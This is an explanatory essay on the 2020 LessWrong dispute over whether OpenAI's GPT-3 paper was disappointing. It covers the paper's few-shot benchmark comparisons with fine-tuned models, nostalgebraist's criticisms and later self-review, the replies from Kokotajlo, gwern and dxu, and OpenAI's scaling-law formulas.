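# Was the GPT-3 paper disappointing? The 2020 dispute among AI alignment writers and how it aged

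## The GPT-3 paper and the terms of the dispute

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. OpenAI, the company that built it, described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The paper reported that a model of this size could attempt many language tasks after reading a handful of solved examples, with no further training. Within days the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the paper "disappointing". An argument followed on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

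That argument produced two readings of the paper. The disappointed reading was that GPT-3's results when given a few examples of a task were unimpressive and showed nothing new beyond size. The scaling reading was that the paper confirmed that larger models keep gaining ability, and that this had large consequences. The two camps disagreed about whether scores would keep rising with size, and about whether GPT-3 learned from its examples or only recognised the kind of task. They also disagreed about whether examples in a prompt could ever replace ordinary training on a task, and about what this implied for general AI. Much of the dispute depends on details of how researchers train and test such a model.

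### Training and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them: a common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, give the standard way to turn these into the probability of a whole text x made of tokens s₁ to sₙ:

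p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During training, the computer compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. This first stage is called pretraining. Any later training, such as training the model to follow instructions, is called post-training, and the GPT-3 described in the paper had none.

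Loss measures how badly the predictions went. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) · [log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1 bit (using base 2). At a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. A lower loss is better. Papers often instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is more intuitive. A perplexity of 20 is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern internet, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, equivalent to losses of about 3.58 and 3.02 nats per word.

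Researchers had already found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and had fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict loss from model size, data or training compute. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so researchers cannot infer from a drop of half a nat whether a model can now add two numbers or answer a question about a paragraph. They need tests of those particular tasks.

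### Models before GPT-3

In 2020 the usual way to do well on such tests was fine-tuning, further training that changes a pretrained model's parameters, normally on labelled examples of one task. The best-known model of this kind came from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text and trained a network of up to 340 million parameters to fill them in. They then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network separately for each task, producing one model per task. The labelled sets in GLUE, a common collection of language tests, ranged from about 2,500 to 392,000 examples. Once pretraining was done, any result in the paper took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors.

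T5, also from Google, scaled the same approach to 11 billion parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) framed every task as producing output text from input text. To get a translation, they gave the model the words "translate English to German:" followed by a sentence. T5 had learned how to respond to this prefix from labelled training pairs that included it, even though the prefix looks like an instruction in plain language.

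GPT-2, by contrast, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and colleagues tested it on question answering, translation and summarising without training it on any of them. They reasoned that the web contains many accidental demonstrations of such tasks. For instance, people quote a French phrase and then give the English, so a model must learn some translation to predict those pages well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 training examples available. It was still far behind the best fine-tuned models. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to help, a prediction that proponents of the scaling reading would later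 cite.

All these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which updates the representation of each token with a weighted average of the others. They differ in which tokens this average can include. BERT uses tokens on both sides, while a GPT model uses only those that came before. Devlin and colleagues had argued that the one-way restriction could seriously hurt performance on tasks such as question answering. So a comparison between GPT-3 and a fine-tuned BERT or T5 reflects differences in both task-specific training and network design.

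### What goes into a prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue. nostalgebraist explained the GPT-3 paper's method with questions about capital cities. In the older style, which GPT-2's makers had used, the prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of France?" and a blank for the answer. In the newer style, the prompt first gives the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, each as a question with its answer, and then asks for the capital of Brazil. After three such pairs, the most likely continuation is the name of a city. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is removed.

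Brown and colleagues distinguish four settings by how much data about the task each one uses:

| Setting | Solved examples of the task | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, as training data | Yes |
| Few-shot | K in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 | No |
| One-shot | One in the prompt, with a description of the task | No |
| Zero-shot | None, only an instruction in ordinary language | No |

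K is the number of solved examples, so the two capitals prompts have K = 0 and K = 3. (In his post nostalgebraist also counted the unanswered question, and gave 1 and 4.)

Fine-tuning usually gives the best scores, but it needs a new dataset for every task, and the model may learn accidental regularities in that dataset. Few-shot prompting needs very little data, though Brown and colleagues conceded that its results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. Zero-shot prompting is the most convenient but can be unfairly hard. They gave the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which is hard because even a person might not know what the table should contain.

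In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in the prompt. The term remained in use, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides in-context learning into the same zero-, one- and few-shot cases. Brown and colleagues treated it as part of a larger idea they called meta-learning, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills during pretraining and uses them at run time to adapt to a task or recognise it. They explain in a footnote that their terms are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it encountered in training.

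The second possibility, often called task location, is that the examples only indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, without teaching it anything. The capitals prompt illustrates this, since no one could learn the capital of Brazil from facts about Paris, Madrid or Vilnius. If the model answers correctly, the fact was already in its parameters, and the examples showed at most that the user wants a short, correct answer. It is much harder to determine whether every few-shot success is of this kind.

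### The experiment

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Only the largest is GPT-3 proper. Most of the models are about twice the size of the one before, but the largest is more than 13 times the size of the second largest. Anyone who wants to know how scores change at the top of the range has to rely on the comparison between those two models.

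Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smaller ones did not do worse because they had less text. The smallest model trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on fewer than two. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web. The rest came from books, English Wikipedia and web pages chosen through links. The architecture was nearly that of GPT-2. The one change the paper lists is that attention layers covering all the preceding text alternate with layers covering mainly a nearby band of it. The context window, the longest stretch of text a model can take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, double that of GPT-2. Its length limits K, since 10 to 100 examples of a typical task fill it.

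The researchers then tested all eight models on more than two dozen existing datasets and some new tasks they had devised, in the zero-, one- and few-shot settings. For each few-shot question, they drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set and placed them before the question. Where the data allowed, they tried several values of K on a separate development set and kept the best, because more examples usually helped but not always. In multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers instead of having it write one. The tests included SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks that was a common benchmark in 2020. It had replaced GLUE, which had become too easy.

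The procedure had a known flaw, which is that training data drawn from much of the web may include test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They then estimated that the effect was small on most datasets, and they flagged or withheld the results that looked doubtful.

OpenAI's researchers did not fine-tune GPT-3. They wrote that this was possible in principle but left it to future work because they were interested in performance without task-specific training. The paper therefore compares a very large model given only prompts with much smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, and it cannot show how a fine-tuned GPT-3 would have performed. The prompted model did better on some tasks but not on many others, and the disappointed reading starts from those scores.

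### The claim about size and examples

The paper's central claim is that larger models are better at in-context learning. Brown and colleagues inferred this from a graph near the beginning, which plots average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size, with a line for each setting. All the lines rise, but the few-shot line rises faster than the zero-shot line, so solved examples appear to help larger models more.

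Brown and colleagues wrote in the graph's caption that the widening gap was "demonstrating" the greater proficiency of large models, but a little further on in the text they wrote that it was "perhaps suggesting" this. The more cautious wording seems right. An average over 42 tests could rise because most scores improve a little or because a few improve enormously, and the tests differ in format and in how well a random guesser would do. Brown and colleagues themselves offered the graph as a heuristic and warned against treating it as a rigorous benchmark. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, still reprinted an adapted version and took it to suggest that large models can do surprisingly well with minimal context.

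### The disputants and the first two weeks

Nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous critic at the centre of the dispute, was not a sceptic about language models. He had written at length about transformers and had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text. He also ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, for which a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote 10 to 20 candidate replies and a separate BERT model scored them. His verdict on GPT-3 began as two Tumblr posts in late May 2020. The first answered another user, who had asked how the new model compared with GPT-2, and said that he had not yet read the paper very carefully. The second discussed a graph he had missed and several experiments he found odd or underused. He then combined them into a single LessWrong post.

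Three of the replies matter most for what follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, thanked nostalgebraist for the criticism but disagreed with much of it. His comment, which treated the paper as a successful prediction, became the most upvoted on the post. The pseudonymous essayist gwern was less polite and compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical referee who faults a paper for not being a different paper. A commenter called dxu had the longest exchange with nostalgebraist and pressed him to say what he would have predicted about a model of this size before seeing the results.

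Outside the thread, gwern gave his view in a section on meta-learning and scaling in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). The discussion also appears in his essay *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the main statement of the scaling reading. On 3 June the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, led with "Meta learning by GPT-3" and linked to nostalgebraist's post. A week later the blogger Scott Alexander brought the disagreement to a wider audience with *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) on Slate Star Codex. He presented it as a summary of questions that others had raised, especially gwern and nostalgebraist.

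Until then, the argument had rested mainly on the paper's graphs, tables and sample texts. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) opened a private test of its API, a service that let outside programmers send text to models in the GPT-3 family and get a continuation back. OpenAI invited them to "program" the service by showing it a few examples of what they wanted, which was few-shot prompting offered as a product. nostalgebraist later admitted that the release had blindsided him. By the end of June, gwern was using the API to write poetry. In *GPT-3*, his account of those experiments, he called the model "qualitatively different" from GPT-2, which nostalgebraist had denied after reading the paper.

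## The case that the paper was disappointing

The post that gave the dispute its name starts with the model and only later gets to the experiments. GPT-3, nostalgebraist wrote, was just a bigger GPT-2. The architecture had hardly changed, and OpenAI had raised one number. As evidence he quoted the GPT-3 paper's own list of earlier transformers, which runs from 213 million parameters in 2017, through BERT and GPT-2, to models of 8, 11 and 17 billion. GPT-3 was the next entry. In his view any of the last three models on the list deserved the name "GPT-3" as much as OpenAI's did, and as little. (That was loose in one case, since the 11-billion-parameter model is T5, which differs from GPT-2 in its design and its training.)

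He found the same move exciting in 2019 and dull in 2020 because GPT-2 had taught people something new. Few knew how much a transformer would gain from sheer size until OpenAI's 2019 paper showed them. By the time of GPT-3, he thought, everyone knew. He was judging the paper by how much it added to what its readers already believed, and even a very good model could add little.

He also objected to what OpenAI had chosen to measure. The GPT-2 paper had reported benchmark scores too, but he had taken those as a kind of joke in good taste. For instance, OpenAI got summaries by putting "tl;dr" after an article and taking whatever GPT-2 wrote next, which nobody would do in practical work. He thought the point was to show how well the model could do with so little preparation, and he compared it to a child prodigy and to a painter who shows off by using the wrong hand.

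He thought the joke had become the goal in the GPT-3 paper, which spent page after page reporting how high the model could score on tests that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use to rank one another's systems. He mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful when people aim at it. He also didn't think the scores were very good, even if benchmarks were the right standard.

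### The scores against fine-tuned models

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's few-shot results with the best published results of other systems, most of them fine-tuned on the task. The table lists the comparisons that matter most for the dispute, starting with those where GPT-3 did worse.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Other system | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | Eight language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | 69.0 |
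| SuperGLUE average | The same | 71.8 | Best fine-tuned model | 89.0 |
| WiC, one of the eight | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | Best fine-tuned model | 76.1 |
| DROP | Answers that need counting or sums over a passage | 36.5 | Best fine-tuned model | 89.1 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exam questions | 46.8 | Best fine-tuned model | 90.0 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 71.2 | Fine-tuned model with document search | 68.0 |
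| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4 | Turing-NLG, not fine-tuned | 68.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 82.8 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 79.4 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers. DROP and parts of the SuperGLUE average use F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. On WiC, random guessing would score 50.

The case for disappointment rests mainly on the SuperGLUE results. GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of BERT-Large but scored only 2.8 points higher, and the best fine-tuned model scored another 17 points above that. The results looked worse to nostalgebraist because earlier transformers had scored too well on the older GLUE tests for those tests to remain useful. He reasoned that a real advance should have done the same to SuperGLUE, but GPT-3 merely did "okay with its dominant hand tied behind its back".

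GPT-3's average of 71.8 was close to BERT-Large's, but its results on individual tasks were very different. It won on four of the eight tasks and lost on four, often by a lot. On COPA, where the system picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, it led by 21 points and came within three of the best fine-tuned model. It also came within three on ReCoRD, a test of filling in missing names in news stories. On WiC it trailed BERT-Large by 20 points. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC question and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3's weak tasks often involve comparing two sentences, and suggested that a model which reads only from left to right may be at a disadvantage there. In a later comment, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-style model needed something like 100 times the parameters to compete with a model like BERT or T5.

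GPT-3's reading comprehension results were also uneven. It scored 85.0 on CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, within three points of the human baseline. On QuAC, also a conversational test, it scored 44.3, about 13 points below a system built on ELMo, a technique older than BERT. Its DROP score of 36.5 was dismal, but still higher than the score DROP's makers reported for a fine-tuned BERT when they published the test.

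GPT-3's wins also need qualifying. The most solid was on TriviaQA, where it beat a system that scored 68.0. That system was fine-tuned on the task and could search an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. But GPT-3 lost to the same system on two similar sets of questions, by 4 points on WebQuestions and by almost 15 on Natural Questions.

GPT-3's widest margin, over 18 points, came on LAMBADA, but the model it beat there was Turing-NLG, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter language model. Since that was a smaller model of the same general kind, the result has no bearing on how prompting compares with fine-tuning. The score also depended heavily on the prompt. The test requires exactly one word, but a language model gets no indication of this and may assign probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank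 exercises with solved examples, and GPT-3's score rose from 76.2 with no examples to 86.4. The same format cut the smallest model's score from 42.7 to 22.0.

GPT-3's lead on PIQA is the doubtful one. A check for test questions in the training data flagged 29% of the questions in PIQA, and removing them lowered GPT-3's score by about 3 points, nearly all of its 3.4-point lead. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier, since a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

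"Matched BERT" is a fair description of GPT-3's SuperGLUE average, but it understates the results on COPA, ReCoRD and TriviaQA. It also leaves out what each system had to work with, as nostalgebraist himself granted. One commenter wrote that after reading gwern's glowing account he had fully expected GPT-3 to set a record on SuperGLUE, and that its failure to do so was his biggest takeaway from the post. nostalgebraist answered that the comparison wasn't like for like, because GPT-3 used fewer labelled examples and did not need a separate copy for each task. He added, however, that several SuperGLUE tasks have tiny training sets, so the difference in data was smaller than it sounded.

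### How much the extra examples helped

The final SuperGLUE score bothered him less than how the score changed as the prompt included more examples. If GPT-3 was interesting because it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, he wanted to see it improve as examples were added. On his first reading, he found only one graph with the number of examples, K, on the x-axis. It showed the SuperGLUE average, and he called it "not encouraging".

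The numbers behind the graph are in the paper's appendix. GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one, and 73.2 with 32. The first example added 10.7 points, and the next 31 together added 4.3. He described the line after the first example as pretty flat and saw little "learning as you go" in it.

Brown and colleagues saw steady improvement in the same curve. They also used it to show that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which had trained on 125,000. This sounds like a direct reply to him, although they had published it first. The difference in how much labelled data each method needs is impressive, but the comparison is weak evidence that the model keeps learning from further examples. BERT-Large scored 69.0, only a tenth of a point more than GPT-3 scored with a single example, so almost any further gain would have been enough to beat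 it.

Nostalgebraist also spotted a flaw in the comparison. Benchmarks usually come with a development set, for trying things out, and a separate test set for the final score. The graph plots GPT-3's development scores against horizontal lines marking the other models' test scores. According to the caption, the two are not directly comparable, and he found it odd to plot them together anyway. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 73.2 on the development set and 71.8 on the test set. That 1.4-point gap is small, but GPT-3's line climbs only 4.3 points over 31 examples, so the gap could move the crossing point a fair way to the right. He also complained that the graph has no error bars.

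The full evaluation used many more labelled examples than a very literal reading of "few-shot" suggests. The caption counts 256 in total, with 32 for each of eight tasks, but for six of those tasks the researchers drew a new set of 32 for every question. Each answer still depended only on the 32 examples in its own prompt.

Parts of this complaint were careless. He had missed a second graph, near the front of the paper, that shows how well models remove random symbols from inside words. The largest models improve markedly as K rises. He admitted the oversight in the second half of his post and called that graph more impressive, but he did not change his mind about the authors' priorities. The graph supported their central claim about size and examples, but he thought this mattered mainly to people who care about the scores.

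gwern was scathing about the oversight. He pointed out that half the graphs in the paper compare zero-, one- and few-shot results, and that these are all different values of K. That is true, and it weakens the charge that Brown and colleagues had ignored the question. Still, three points on a curve can show that examples help without showing whether the twentieth does anything that the second did not, and that was what he had asked.

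### Five invented words

The result he liked best takes up about a page of the paper. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 made-up words with their definitions and asked it to use each one in a sentence. For "farduddle", defined as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about playing tag with a little sister who got excited and started doing "these crazy farduddles". For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it made up the past tense "screeghed" and wrote that two people screeghed at each other for several minutes before going out for ice cream.

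Linguists who study children use tests like this. The best known is the wug test, in which a child sees a picture of a made-up creature called a wug and then has to say what two of them are called. nostalgebraist noted that earlier language models had struggled with such tasks, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had focused on them in his critique of GPT-2. Success on such a task provides evidence about language that a slightly higher benchmark score doesn't. He would have expected the paper to give this result the most prominence.

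Instead, he wrote, OpenAI's researchers had tried it six times, reported six successes and moved on. The paper does print six invented words, but a person wrote the sentence for the first one to show GPT-3 what to do, so the model itself got five out of five. Brown and colleagues did say that they produced the examples in one sitting and didn't drop or retry any. They judged every sentence correct or at least plausible, and concluded that GPT-3 was "at least proficient" at the task.

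Five sentences graded by the people who built the model are weak evidence, and they give no usable success rate. The paper shows only GPT-3's answers, so readers can't tell whether a model with 13 billion parameters would have done just as well, which is the first thing one would ask in a paper about size. The same researchers had plotted performance against model size for some 40 other tasks, most of them less interesting to nostalgebraist.

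Sentences with invented words like "farduddle" are harder to mark by computer than arithmetic, but OpenAI could have paid people to mark a few hundred of them, as it paid people to judge news articles elsewhere in the paper. For each of several models, it asked around 80 people in the United States whether short articles were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, barely better than guessing, and 86% of the time about the output of a deliberately bad model.

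The news experiment also counts against nostalgebraist, whose post did not discuss it. He had written that the authors cared almost entirely about benchmark scores, but this experiment tested what he most admired in these models, the quality of their prose, at all eight sizes. His case against the reasoning tests was stronger. His longest argument was that the arithmetic problems could not show whether GPT-3 was learning a task or recognising it, whatever its score.

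### A disappointing paper or a disappointing model

During his exchange with dxu, nostalgebraist tried to explain that he could criticise the paper without thinking little of language models. He asked readers to imagine a dog owner who reads a study "demonstrating" that dogs feel empathy for people. The owner says the methods are clumsy, and then has to argue with people who take him for a sceptic about dogs. He has never doubted that his dog feels empathy, but he thinks the study is a poor way to look at something complicated and plainly real.

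Similarly, he believed that GPT-2 already had a real if noisy grasp of most of what the language benchmarks test. He had watched it use words subtly and follow the many hints in a prompt. Its writing in his own experiments impressed him more than the few-shot scores of the much larger GPT-3. He thought fine-tuning was already a proven way to find out what a model had learned, even with small datasets, so he didn't see what few-shot prompting added as a probe. He expected larger models to keep getting better at predicting text, but he doubted whether their few-shot scores on particular tasks would improve too.

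He also limited his claim. One valuable thing is enough to show that a paper has value, but showing that it has none would require ruling out everything in it. He said he was doing neither, only reporting that he had considered the candidates he could think of and rejected each one. The post itself was less modest, which made the comment threads longer.

Later he distinguished the paper from the model more clearly. In his retrospective review he wrote that the paper did very little to push the limits of NLP, even though GPT-3 was probably capable of doing so, and in a 2021 essay he made the same complaint about how people were testing such models in general. In May 2020 the distinction was less clear. He called GPT-3 "so little of an advance" and said he was still waiting for evidence that 175 billion parameters amounted to a new "character" and not his old, goofy friend from the GPT-2 days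 with a makeover. Both remarks were judgments of the model, so readers had some reason to think he was criticizing GPT-3 itself.

### How readers took it

One reader commented on the post's downvotes. He had calculated that it received less karma per vote than nostalgebraist's earlier posts, and he thought this was undeserved because the post was civil and well reasoned. He hoped nostalgebraist would keep writing about the limits of AI, since he did not expect larger versions of existing architectures to lead to general AI.

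Part of nostalgebraist's irritation was with the hype he expected. He had conceded that, name aside, this was "a perfectly decent scaling-up-transformers paper". He explained that he had been harsh because people would hear "GPT-3" and assume a step as large as the one to GPT-2, and he wanted to counter that assumption before it spread.

That explanation annoyed another commenter more than the criticism had. When he heard "GPT-3", he had thought "like GPT-2, except one more", which turned out to be about right, so he blamed any disappointment on nostalgebraist's expectations. He objected more to what he called hype management. Both sides agreed on what was in the paper, so in his view the choice between "as predicted, larger models continue to perform better" and "a mere confirmation" depended on what one guessed everybody else would think and which way one wanted to push them. He liked the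 post as an expert's account of his own taste, but less as an attempt to steer the group.

nostalgebraist mostly accepted the general point, but he said there was a disagreement about facts underneath. Had the paper only reported that a bigger model predicts text better and does better without examples, he would have had no quarrel with it. As he read it, though, Brown and colleagues were presenting few-shot learning as a new ability that properly appears only at the new scale, and readers such as gwern and dxu were impressed for that reason. He thought they were mistaken. He also admitted that he should have spent less of the post on the name and more on the few-shot results.

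gwern remembered the reception differently. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) he wrote that the paper had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on benchmarks. "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", he said, "was the consensus". Half a year later the paper had won a Best Paper award and researchers were explaining that they had seen it coming. His earlier essay *Scaling Hypothesis* told much the same story, of remarkably little interest from researchers and little public discussion that was not "snidely dismissive".

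One academic who had no part in the LessWrong argument made a complaint almost identical to nostalgebraist's first. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, told the technology site VentureBeat on 1 June 2020 that GPT-3 reminded him of an oil-rich country putting up a very tall skyscraper. A lot of money and engineering goes into such a building, he said, but "there is no scientific advancement per se" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). He was sure that companies and other academics would be happy to use the models, but he did not think they fundamentally changed progress in AI.

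The claimed consensus did not exist on the forum where the disappointed post appeared. Readers there marked the post down and gave their highest score to Kokotajlo's reply against it. One commenter called the few-shot arithmetic some of the most revolutionary results of the decade and GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI", meaning an early form of general AI. Another said the paper had raised his probability that current techniques would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%. Some readers did sympathize with the post, including the one who had expected a SuperGLUE record. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander also treated the question as open, writing that discussion was still in its early stages and that he broadly trusted both gwern and nostalgebraist on AI.

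So gwern may have been right about many machine-learning researchers, but he was wrong about the people who were arguing with him. nostalgebraist had written as if most people were enthusiastic and he was pushing back, so each seems to have thought he was in the minority.

### His review of his own post

In LessWrong's yearly review, users revisit older posts and vote on how well they have lasted. For the review of 2020, whose results came out in February 2022, nostalgebraist assessed his own post. He thought it held up well and that the new evidence tended to support it.

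He stood by two criticisms in particular. He said the term "meta-learning" had made little sense to begin with and had since confused a lot of people. He also thought the central comparison was weak, because OpenAI had a model that could probably do new things and its researchers had spent most of the paper reproducing BERT's results with it. He paraphrased their punchline as "Our 175B model can do as well as BERT" and thought it was, if anything, an accidental argument against prompting.

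nostalgebraist wrote that the comments had made him seriously question whether to keep posting on LessWrong. He kept posting, and readers responded well to his later pieces, even those that repeated the same arguments. He had no good theory about why. One reader suggested the difference was that the 2020 post was about a paper and the later ones were about GPT-3 itself. nostalgebraist replied that the main claim in both was that few-shot results were "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive".

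He also took some things back. He called his complaint about the name GPT-3 an "inane gripe" that he should have kept apart from his serious points. When he wrote it, he had forgotten that he once made a similar fuss about the name GPT-2. He also said it was "just wrong, even as hyperbole" to have called this about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020. The paper covered a larger jump in scale than earlier ones, and he thought it was valuable to know what happens over such a jump even if the answer is "nothing especially novel".

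That sentence rested on a belief he had held too firmly, that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones. He had picked up this impression from other work and had written as though it were established and everybody agreed. He now said that they "clearly" had not. He still believed it but acknowledged that it remained in dispute.

This retraction weakens the original post more than his others do. His opening complaint assumed that by 2020 everyone knew what a bigger transformer would do. If they didn't know, then they learned something from the experiment at 175 billion parameters, even if the scores were ordinary. Kokotajlo had made that point originally.

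## The case that the paper confirmed a prediction about scale

In the top-voted reply to nostalgebraist's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the criticism amounted to calling the paper a rehash of GPT-2. He thought the paper instead confirmed OpenAI's 2019 prediction that scaling up the same architecture would bring more impressive and more general abilities.

On this view, a result is no worse for having been predicted. A correct prediction counts for more when it could easily have been wrong, so the reply depends on how much doubt there was about scaling before May 2020, and there was a fair amount. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who had looked at recent scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Doubling model size had raised the best score by only 1.5 points, and those researchers concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware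 and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without any examples in its prompt.

Even gwern, the main advocate of the scaling reading, admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that models such as T5 and Turing-NLG had made him think the curves were starting to bend. He had thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

One commenter under the post had read some of the earlier work on large transformers but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and suspected a catch that would stop the easy gains. Although the paper had nothing new in it, it moved him from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up. That raised his odds from 3:2 to 9:1, which means he treated the result as six times as likely if scaling works as if it doesn't.

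Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, thought it confirmed a slightly different idea. He had long heard people suggest that ordinary training on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks could produce a general ability to adapt to new ones, and he thought GPT-3 demonstrated this powerfully.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is that the prediction was vague. "More impressive and general" is loose, and in 2019 OpenAI had mainly said that it expected more data and computing power to help. Almost any improvement would have counted as a success, so settling the dispute this way would require an earlier prediction that was specific enough to be proved wrong.

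### The quarrel over hindsight

The commenter dxu made this demand of nostalgebraist, asking what his experience would have led him to predict about a 175-billion-parameter model before he saw one. If it would not have led him to predict anything definite, dxu argued, calling the results unsurprising was just hindsight bias.

nostalgebraist thought the question was beside his point, but answered it. He would have predicted better next-word prediction, by extending the line from GPT-2 through the larger models that followed it. He would have expected scores on particular tasks to rise as well, both with fine-tuning and without it, since the GPT-2 paper had already shown zero-shot scores rising with size. And he would have predicted that fine-tuned models would stay well ahead of prompted ones on most tasks. The paper, he said, showed existing trends continuing to 175 billion parameters. He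 even cited Kokotajlo in support: the new observation confirmed a prediction that was familiar, though untested.

dxu was not satisfied, and called this the trivial prediction that trends persist to some unknown degree. A real forecast would have included a view of how far language models were from human reasoning and where their scores might flatten out. dxu also thought nostalgebraist kept mixing up whether a result was useful with whether it was informative. He had offered BERT as an example of a new technique whose value was obvious from the first paper. But BERT's makers had introduced a better training method, dxu replied, while OpenAI had taken an existing method to a size that nobody had tried. One can learn a great deal from such an experiment before anybody has a use for the model.

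The last point seems right, and nostalgebraist largely conceded it in his later review.

The charge of hindsight is only partly fair. nostalgebraist gave his forecast after he had seen the results, and he mostly gave the direction of the effects and not their size. But his forecast that fine-tuned models would stay ahead could have been wrong, and they did stay ahead on most tests.

dxu offered no earlier forecast either. Nor did gwern, who made the same accusation with more relish, mocking people who would say that they had "predicted it all along, how boring". In his essay he asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that all this would happen where it did, and answered: "Not that I know of." In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would go on record about which abilities a model of 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have. So neither camp had forecast what GPT-3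 would be able to do. Some of OpenAI's researchers had, however, forecast its loss.

### The forecast that OpenAI had made

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published formulas for the loss of a transformer. All ten of them also worked on GPT-3. They had trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found three regularities:

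L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions), D the number of training tokens, and C the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance, and the third also assumes that the developer divides the computation well between model size and training data.

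These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%, and doubling the compute cuts it by a little over 3%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A short, wide model came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's dimensions.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this looks odd next to the exponents, because a given relative increase in data lowers the loss more than the same increase in parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation was that larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given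 loss with less text.

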